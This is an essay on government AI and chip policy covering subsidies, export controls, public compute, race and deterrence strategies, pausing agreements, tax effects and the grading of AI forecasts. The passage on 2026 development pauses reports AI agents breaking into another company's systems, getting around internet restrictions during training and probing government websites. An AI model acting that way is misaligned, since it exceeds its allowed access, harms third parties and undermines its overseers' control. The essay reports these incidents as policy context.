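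SEMATECH began by developing manufacturing processes, then shifted towards projects with equipment makers. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that its spending on these projects rose from under 30 million dollars to about 130 million within two years. Three members left in 1992 and 1993 and complained about the change. The fees also favoured large firms. Members paid 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of 1 million dollars and a maximum of 15 million, so a firm with sales of 20 million paid 5 per cent and one with sales of 5 billion paid 0.3 per cent. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80 per cent of the research money went to projects expected to give usable results within one to three years.

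### How far the cases show cause

The VLSI project and SEMATECH both worked on the next step of a trend that had lasted for years, for firms that already had customers and put in their own money. The Fifth Generation project chose a design for machine intelligence before anyone knew which design would work. This difference plausibly explains the different results, but three cases can't establish that.

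Japan's chip makers also had good quality control and could pay for new factories with income from their other businesses. American chip makers recovered partly because demand for personal computers grew quickly just as they were moving from memory chips to processors. Either industry might have done about as well without its programme.

Japan tried a similar approach again when its chip industry slumped in the 1990s. Policymakers launched what Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, calls "an armada of projects" modelled on VLSI, but Sigurdson, writing in 2004, still described an industry trying to regain its lead. This is evidence against the idea that a joint laboratory is enough on its own. It is weaker evidence that such laboratories are useless, because governments tend to start them when an industry is already in trouble.

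The economists Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other firms and estimated that members cut their total research spending by about 300 million dollars a year. They took this as a sign that the firms had stopped duplicating one another's work. Suppose 14 firms each plan the same 10-million-dollar experiment. If the consortium runs it once for all of them, research spending falls by 130 million dollars and every firm still gets the result. Irwin and Klenow concluded that such savings do not justify a subsidy, because they already give firms a reason to cooperate.

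Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, could not reproduce many of the published results, and found that 12 of the 71 firms in the sample were not directly involved in making or designing chips. They added 46 firms and five years of data. Most of their estimates still pointed to lower research spending by members, but with very wide margins of error. They also argue that a fall in spending does not show whether the subsidy was worthwhile, because sharing early-stage research can make profitable further projects that no firm would have started alone.

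The clearest evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members paid more after federal funding ended than before, so they evidently thought it was worth the fee. But by then they apparently no longer needed the subsidy, and their willingness to pay is weak evidence of whether taxpayers got their money back.

When more firms qualify for a grant than the budget allows, a government can get better evidence of the grant's effect by choosing among them by lottery and comparing the winners with the losers a few years later. This works for research grants and training schemes, but not for a single national laboratory.

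### How today's instruments depend on trends

The usual economic case for supporting chip makers is that each firm has too little reason to invest, because it pays the whole cost while other firms gain from some of what it learns. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, estimated that firms keep most of what they learn from producing chips, but that a significant fraction reaches other firms. *Managing technological sovereignty*, a review of research on semiconductor policy, concludes that results depend more on how specific the policy instruments are and how governments combine them than on any one instrument. For example, a factory subsidy is of little use without engineers and electricity.

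| Instrument | What it relies on | What happens if the forecast is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory subsidies | Growing demand for the kind of chip the plant makes | The plant runs half empty, or opens a generation late |
| Public computing capacity | Heavy use in the first few years | If prices fall faster than expected, the state has bought too early |
| Power supply | Growing demand for electricity | Homes, factories and vehicles can use the surplus |
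| Export controls | AI that needs ever more and better chips | The rival catches up through better algorithms or its own chips |
| Research funding | Little, if it covers several approaches | Money goes to an approach that fails |
| Skills | Little, if the training is general | Some people train for jobs that AI later takes over |

Export controls delay a rival much longer when they stop its computing power from growing than when they merely keep it behind. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Suppose such controls leave a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute, and new algorithms spread freely. If the rival's compute then stops growing, its effective compute rises only through algorithmic progress, at 2.5-fold a year, and the rival takes two and a half years to reach the leader's present level. If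 its compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's, its effective compute rises 13-fold a year and the delay is only 11 months.

A ban also gives the rival's own chip makers a protected market. This was part of the argument for relaxing the American rules in December 2025, when President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The argument against selling is that each chip adds to the rival's computing power immediately, while its domestic industry would need years to make a substitute.

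### The main national programmes

The programmes differ greatly in how much of the promised money has turned into factories and machines.

| | Committed | Delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 39 billion dollars for chip factories under a 2022 law, plus a tax credit that rose from 25 to 35 per cent for plants entering service from 2026 | Contracts for about 33 billion by January 2025, with payment as firms reach agreed stages |
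| China | 344 billion yuan (about 47 billion dollars) for a third national chip fund in 2024, and 60 billion yuan for an AI fund in 2025 | No complete public record of payments |
| European Union | 43 billion euros of public and private money for chips by 2030, and 20 billion announced in 2025 for very large AI computing sites | Nineteen smaller AI computing sites selected by the end of 2025 |
| Japan | More than 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, including about 1.2 trillion in the 2026 budget | A subsidised TSMC plant in production since late 2024, and trial transistors from the state-backed firm Rapidus in 2025 |
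| United Kingdom | An extra 1 billion pounds towards a 20-fold rise in public AI computing by 2030 | A 225-million-pound AI supercomputer in Bristol, in full service since July 2025 |

The American government can take a long time to pay the subsidies it promises. Intel, for example, won 7.9 billion dollars in November 2024 and had received 2.2 billion by August 2025. The government then converted the remainder, along with money from a defence programme, into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. Taxpayers now share in any profit, but the government also has a financial interest in a firm whose competitors it subsidises.

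China's spending is the hardest to judge. METI's older figures put the first national fund at 139 billion yuan and the budgets of local government funds at about 333 billion in 2017, so counting only the national fund misses most of the money. METI also found that direct subsidies were 1.3 to 4.1 per cent of sales for Chinese chip firms from 2009 to 2017, and at most 0.5 per cent for the Japanese firms in the VLSI project. The Japanese firms also sold many other products, which makes their percentage look smaller. Sigurdson estimates that in its early years the project added research money worth 3 to 4 per cent of Japanese chip sales.

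The EU aims to raise its share of the world chip market to 20 per cent by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that the European Commission's own forecast was 11.7 per cent, and that the Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the expected funding. Member states and companies decide on the rest. Three months later, Intel cancelled the largest planned factory, in Magdeburg, Germany.

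The British government set its target as a multiple of computing, so the cost depends on a price trend that the government doesn't control. If price-performance improves by 30 per cent a year, a 20-fold increase over five years requires more than five times the original spending. At the recent rate of 49 per cent a year, it requires less than three times.

### A public computer that loses value

Suppose a state spends 500 million euros on AI chips for its universities and plans to run them for six years. If the computing a euro buys grows by 30 per cent a year, the same computing would cost 385 million euros after one year, 228 million after three and 104 million after six. A one-year delay between delivery and full use therefore wastes about 115 million euros. That is a good reason to have the power connection, the staff and a queue of research projects ready before the chips arrive.

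The machine also falls behind the leading developers, and much faster. The computing power used at any one time in the largest training run has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a public machine that starts with a tenth of the largest run's power has less than 0.3 per cent of the power of the largest run three years later. A state that wants its scientists to train models as large as the companies' has to buy a new machine almost every year. A machine used to test models, train students or run climate simulations remains useful for longer.

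The state could also buy a third of the chips now, a third after two years and a third after four. The table compares the total computing over the six years. One unit is what a million euros of today's chips can do in a year.

| Price-performance after today | Buy everything now | Buy in three parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops improving | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Improves by 30 per cent a year | 3,000 | 3,080 |
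| Improves by 49 per cent a year | 3,000 | 4,120 |

At the usual rate of 30 per cent, buying everything now and buying in parts provide nearly the same total computing. Buying everything now gives researchers three times as much in the first two years, while buying in parts gives them almost twice as much in the last two. Buying in parts also lets the state switch to a better design, or stop if nobody uses the machine. But it depends on the government keeping its promise to pay in year four, and finance ministries often prefer to approve one large purchase.

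### Racing for a lead, or deterring rivals

Governments that take a singularity seriously also need a policy towards other countries. One proposal is to reach it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a clear lead over China because only the leader can slow down for safety without falling behind. If the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four months, a six-month lead means the leader's systems can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the rival's. The leader could spend three months on tests and still be ahead.

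A race gives the leading state reasons not to use the time its lead provides. Its government can't be sure how large the lead is, and a rival that steals the finished model catches up immediately. A rival that fears permanent defeat may also take more risks with its own systems or try to stop the leader by force.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with attacks on data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would try. The strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and building more chips at home. Its main attraction is that it does not require rivals to trust one another.

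Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is easy to recognise. AI progress is gradual, so a government threatening to attack a rival's AI project would have to guess when the project had become dangerous enough to attack. A wrong guess could start a war. This kind of deterrence also depends on AI needing large, visible data centres. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today. If chips get 36 per cent faster each year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, training the same system three years later takes about 2,500 chips, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. Deterrence might still work against the first state to reach a given capability, since that state needs the most chips.

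### Slowing the pace by agreement

Advocates of a slower pace argue that safety research and law take time, and that nobody can undo the worst mistakes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38 per cent of computer scientists saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction. However, about two-thirds of those surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

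In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

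By then developers had paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model planned for October.

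These pauses are evidence that a company can stop when it finds a specific fault in its own systems, but only weak evidence that competitors would hold back together for long. At a four-month doubling time, a rival that keeps working through another company's two-week pause gains only about 8 per cent in time horizon. During a six-month pause, the rival's time horizon would nearly triple.

Governments have so far compelled AI companies to do little. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel can keep either country from mistaking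 an accident for an attack, even if the two never agree on a limit.

A binding limit would probably apply to training compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. But algorithms improve, so a fixed limit would restrict developers less over time. If algorithmic efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, governments would have to lower the limit by 60 per cent every year to hold effective compute steady. They would also have to find secret training runs, which get easier to hide as the limit falls. An agreement could therefore slow the largest projects for some years more easily than it could stop progress.

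### Spreading access widely

Some people worry less about which country leads than about a few companies controlling the technology. O'Neill and colleagues propose that societies treat AI as a commons, a shared resource that its users govern together. They would favour tools that people direct over agents that act on their own, and they would cap the resources AI may use. They want the cap because greater efficiency can increase use, which is known as the Jevons paradox and which they call the rebound effect. The price elasticity of demand for AI is close to one, so extra use might cancel all or only part of the savings from better efficiency.

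Wide access would let more countries, scientists and small firms benefit, and would leave no single owner with decisive power, but it would also give more people dangerous abilities. A developer can withdraw a hosted model after discovering that it helps people make a pathogen, but nobody can recall a published one. A state could partly widen access by publishing older models, paying for public use of newer ones, and restricting the few abilities that worry its security agencies most. Companies can avoid the resource cap by moving their data centres to countries without one.

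### Preparing incomes and taxes

Korinek treats automation as a change in what is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and people were plentiful, so most lived near subsistence. Industry made labour the scarce factor, and incomes in advanced countries rose about 20-fold. In his model of an economy with human-level AI and capable robots, output is

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is machines that can do any human job. Labour and machines are added together because an employer can replace one with the other. Output can then grow much faster, since firms can build more machines whenever they need them. But nobody will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work.

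If a machine costs 50 dollars an hour today and its cost falls as price-performance improves by 30 per cent a year, the most a person could earn for the same work falls to about 13 dollars an hour in five years and under 4 in ten. This only happens if machines can do the whole job. If an essential part still needs a person, automating the rest can raise that person's pay.

The state's revenue would change too. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to the owners of capital, and the state taxes wages at 40 per cent and capital income at 20. It collects 32. Automation then raises output to 150 but cuts labour's share to 30 per cent. Wage taxes fall from 24 to 18, capital taxes rise from 8 to 21, and the state collects 39. This is more money but only 26 per cent of output, just as more people need support. To keep collecting 32 per cent, the state would have to raise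 the tax on capital income to about 29 per cent.

A small country that rents its AI from foreign companies is in a worse position. If half the capital income goes to owners the country cannot tax, its tax revenue falls to 28.5, even though its economy has grown by half. International tax rules may therefore matter more to such a country than a national chip factory does.

O'Neill and colleagues propose a wealth tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The argument for acting early is that people without wages have little bargaining power, so such payments may be harder to secure later. But the mass unemployment that would justify the cost has not happened yet, and a heavy tax on capital could discourage the investment that makes the economy richer. Korinek's list of challenges also includes education, competition policy and social stability, and he considers them worth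 studying even if full human-level AI does not arrive soon.

### Measures worth taking on any forecast

Sarma and colleagues consider the common argument that a state should prepare for early transformative AI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Suppose a programme costs a billion dollars a year for twenty years and would prevent a loss of 200 billion. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of that loss is above 10 per cent. But someone who assumes a loss of 20 trillion can justify the same programme at a chance of one in a thousand, and almost any other programme as well. Premature rules also have drawbacks. Small firms find it harder than large ones to afford compliance, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented.

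Sarma and colleagues therefore separate measures that depend on a date from those that do not. They count strict safety requirements in the near term as a bet on early AI, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs as a bet on late AI. The following are useful either way:

- Technical staff in government who can judge companies' claims. Even if progress stops, officials will be buying and regulating today's systems for decades.
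- Independent tests of AI systems before release, with access to the models. A dangerous ability matters once it exists, whether or not anyone is selling it.
- Continuous records of compute, prices and the use of AI at work. They are cheap, and nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.
- Steady funding for research and training, spread over several approaches. Stopping and restarting with each new forecast wastes people and equipment.
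- Regular contact with other governments about incidents.

Improving the power grid makes sense whether or not the forecast is right, provided homes and industry would use the electricity anyway. The case for a power station that only a planned data centre needs depends on the forecast, unless the developer signs a contract to pay for it. The case for supporting a leading-edge chip factory also depends on the forecast, though a country might still want one as insurance against a blockade or an earthquake elsewhere.

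Sarma and colleagues would wait for evidence of job losses before paying for large programmes to help displaced workers, but they point out that benefit systems and retraining capacity take years to legislate and set up. A government can pass the law now, test the payment system on a small group and hold off on spending until unemployment rises.

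## How to check forecasts and revise the plan

A government that holds off spending until unemployment rises has to decide beforehand which unemployment figure it will use and how high that figure must go. Otherwise officials will argue about the threshold later, and those who like the current plan will find reasons to keep it. Planners can get an idea from the record of published forecasts of how large the errors can be and how much a forecast's score depends on who grades it.

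### Kurzweil's predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 for 2009. He graded 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were only a few years from coming true. Together, these make up 86 per cent of the predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another count by Kurzweil, of 102 successes out of 108 predictions, or 94 per cent.

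*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the same predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their grades, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 30 per cent in a second group of volunteers. Much of the gap between the volunteers' grades and Kurzweil's own comes from how people read vague sentences. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct because people carried music players in their pockets. *Kurzweil's predictions*, an online discussion, notes that he read nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. The volunteers may have read such clauses against him, or not known how far some technologies had spread.

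These percentages have no baseline, since nobody knows how a well-informed person's 1999 predictions would have scored. The statements also depend on one another, so one wrong assumption about display glasses can make several false. Easy predictions count as much as bold ones. For example, under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers were to mark "People will breathe oxygen" as simply true.

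The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that assessors graded 12 per cent as true, 12 per cent as weakly true and 52 per cent as false. The failed predictions included phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes.

Kurzweil also got the hardware wrong. He expected about 6,000 dollars to buy 20 million billion calculations per second by 2019. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a sceptic's blog post, estimated that this was about 1,000 times too high, but it compared the forecast with a single desktop computer. An AI chip from 2020, which Carlsmith uses as an example, is a fairer comparison. At that chip's price, 6,000 dollars bought about 60 trillion operations per second, so the forecast was about 330 times too high. That is more than eight doublings,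 or 22 years of progress at the rate AI chips improve.

A prediction about society can fail even when the technology arrives. Kurzweil expected most lessons and meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The tools existed by then, but most people started using them only in 2020, because of the pandemic.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario and finds that, overall, measured progress ran at about 0.65 times the predicted pace. If progress continued at that pace, the scenario's rapid takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expect growth in compute and staff to slow, which would move the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

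The score depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace, so the median of all 15 is 0.84. The AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, because it considers compute a less central measure of AI progress. Its forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research scored low more because the starting value was wrong than because growth was slow. Project members explained in the comments that they had lowered their estimate of that value after METR's experiment with programmers.

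The Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts differently, by looking up the probability that people had given to what actually happened. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Over four AI questions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. All four errors were in the same direction, so they probably came from one shared mistake about the pace of AI.

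The same people expected too much of climate technology. Individual forecasters also did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people with results a year later. The table also includes two climate forecasts by superforecasters from the 2022 study.

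| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 81% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |
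| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 320,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores fairly well, but some of their forecasts of how the world would respond were too high and others were too low. Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from using an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion.

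Cotra's biological anchors model also did better on hardware than on algorithms. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, her forecasts of spending and computing per dollar were close. But she assumed that algorithms improve by 30 per cent a year, based mainly on one study of an easy task, and the retrospective puts the true figure at 200 per cent. Over five years, that is a 240-fold gain instead of a fourfold one. A planner should therefore forecast hardware, AI ability and social effects separately, since accuracy on hardware is little evidence of accuracy on the other two.

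### Writing a plan that can be proved wrong

A plan is testable only if it names a data series, its source, the range the planner expects at each review date, and what the planner will do if the figure falls outside that range. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) similarly lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts on Aschenbrenner's essay.

Planners often have to choose between a series that is easy to measure and one that matters more. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures forecasters give the most weight to how much AI speeds up research, although they find time horizons easier to measure. A firm or agency can often avoid this choice by using its own records.

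Suppose a research agency opens a computing centre at the end of 2026 with 100 units of computing, each costing a million dollars. Its users need 40 units, and their demand has grown 40 per cent a year for five years. The agency could add a second phase of another 100 units, which would take 18 months to deliver. On the present trend, users will fill the first phase in September 2029, so the agency should order the second in March 2028. It sets a review for the end of 2027 and writes down the following:

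| Series | Source | End of 2026 | Expected at end of 2027 | If lower | If higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing that users need | The centre's log of jobs run and jobs waiting | 40 units | 45 to 70 units | Postpone the order and review again in six months | Order at once and rent until delivery |
| Computing per dollar | Suppliers' quotes for one fixed test job | 1 | 1.05 to 1.6 | Ask for more money or order less | Reduce the budget |

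The ranges extend one standard deviation either side of the trend, calculated using the random walk formula with a K of 0.2. Even if the trend continues, each figure has about a one in three chance of falling outside its range. The agency can accept that many false alarms because its first response costs little. It should require stronger evidence before cancelling the second phase.

At the review, the agency starts from the latest demand figure and recalculates the average growth over all six years. The table shows three possible results if prices fall as expected.

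| Case | Demand at end of 2027 | New average growth | First phase full | Order second phase | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster | 80 units | 49% | July 2028 | At once | $77 million |
| On trend | 56 units | 40% | September 2029 | March 2028 | $73 million |
| Slower | 42 units | 33% | January 2031 | July 2029 | $52 million |

In the faster case, the agency is already late. It will have to rent computing for about 11 months, and by the end of that time it will be 45 units short. In the slower case, it saves 21 million dollars by waiting for cheaper chips.

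The agency can't use its log to anticipate a sudden change in what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers to watch for: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to hold a review early. Sarma and colleagues also consider annual reviews too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. In general, the time between reviews plus the time needed to act should be shorter than the warning time the planner expects.

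### How revising goes wrong

After a forecast fails, planners may be tempted to reinterpret it. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, then defended the prediction by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. A review makes this error when it uses a definition or deadline missing from the original plan. To catch it, the planner should have someone else grade the forecast from its original wording, and should decide beforehand how to count partial successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has scored 48 per cent since 2018 when only full hits count, and 57 per cent with half credit for partial ones.

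When a measure does need to change, the planner should publish the result under both versions. The AI Futures Project did this when it found an error in its graph of time horizons. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve and 1.04 times as fast as on the curve its model had actually produced.

When scores reach a benchmark's ceiling, AI progress can appear to have stalled. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 81 per cent. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5 to 10 per cent of them. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported that at least 59 per cent had tests that reject correct answers. Those faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model that had not seen the answers could hardly score above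 84 per cent. The median forecast was 88 per cent.

When a test reaches its ceiling, the best models usually score close together just below the highest possible score and fail the same problems, while their scores on harder tests keep rising. The planner should work out the highest possible score before making a forecast, and start using a harder test while the old one still distinguishes between the models. The agency's log should also include jobs that couldn't run. If it counted only the jobs that ran, demand would appear to stop at 100 units, the machines' capacity.

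People also mistake a single new model for a change of trend. In late 2025, the median expert in a survey predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33 per cent, and concludes that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. That may be right, but a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so the result is weaker evidence of a jump than the percentages alone would be.

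It is an error to base the new forecast on the latest change alone. In the slower case, the agency's demand grew only 5 per cent in a year. If the agency extended that rate, it would expect to fill the first phase in 18 years and would cancel the second. At the average growth rate over six years, it would fill the first phase in 2031. Before taking an irreversible step, the planner should recalculate the range from the first reading that fell outside it, then wait for a second reading outside the new range. If the trend hasn't changed, two readings in a row will fall below their ranges only about one time in forty.

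Forecasters who profit from a forecast are hard to deal with because they may also be the best informed. IEEE Spectrum notes that Kurzweil's businesses, including nine-day courses for executives at $15,000, depended on the credibility of his vision. The agency department that would run the second phase probably also forecasts the demand for it. A run of errors in the direction that benefits the forecaster suggests bias. For example, an unbiased forecaster would have only a 1 in 64 chance of forecasting too high six times in a row. The agency should keep every past forecast in a log that another department manages.

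A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project gave itself a score of 0.65 and published the spreadsheet, so others can check the grades. One of its forecasters later said on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, which would raise the score.

### Acting when the probabilities are in dispute

When a review is due, experts may still disagree about what comes next, and their forecasting records do not show who is right. In the 2022 study, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later.

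The planner can instead work out how probable an outcome has to be before the decision changes. Let E be the loss from acting too early and L the loss from acting too late. If p is the probability that the need will arise, acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p) × E, and waiting has one of p × L. The two are equal when

p = E / (E + L)

and above that probability the planner should act.

If the agency orders in March 2028 and demand is then slow, it loses 30 million dollars, of which 21 million comes from buying the chips too soon and 9 million from running idle machines. If it waits until July 2029 and demand stays on trend, suppose that delayed research and emergency rental cost it 70 million after the savings on chips. Ordering in March 2028 is then the better choice if the probability of on-trend demand is above 30 / (30 + 70), or 30 per cent. If one expert puts that probability at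 40 per cent and another at 80, both should want to order, because both estimates are above 30 per cent.

The estimate of losses deserves as much debate as the probability. If the loss from waiting could be between 45 and 120 million, the break-even probability falls from 40 per cent at the low end to 20 per cent at the high end.

A cheaper intermediate step can make the dispute less important. Suppose reserving an early delivery slot with a supplier costs 5 million dollars and reduces the other losses from a late order to 20 million.

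| Loss in millions of dollars | Demand is slow | Demand is on trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order in March 2028 | 30 | 0 |
| Reserve a slot | 5 | 25 |
| Wait until July 2029 | 0 | 70 |

The agency should now wait if it puts the chance of on-trend demand below 10 per cent, reserve a slot if the chance is between 10 and 50 per cent, and order if it is above 50 per cent. An expert who estimates 20 per cent and one who estimates 40 per cent would previously have disagreed about whether to order, but both should now choose the reservation.

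When the break-even probability is this low, a planner should be wary of treating an expert's estimate of 5 per cent as a reason to wait. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a chance of less than 2.5 per cent, and it happened within three years.
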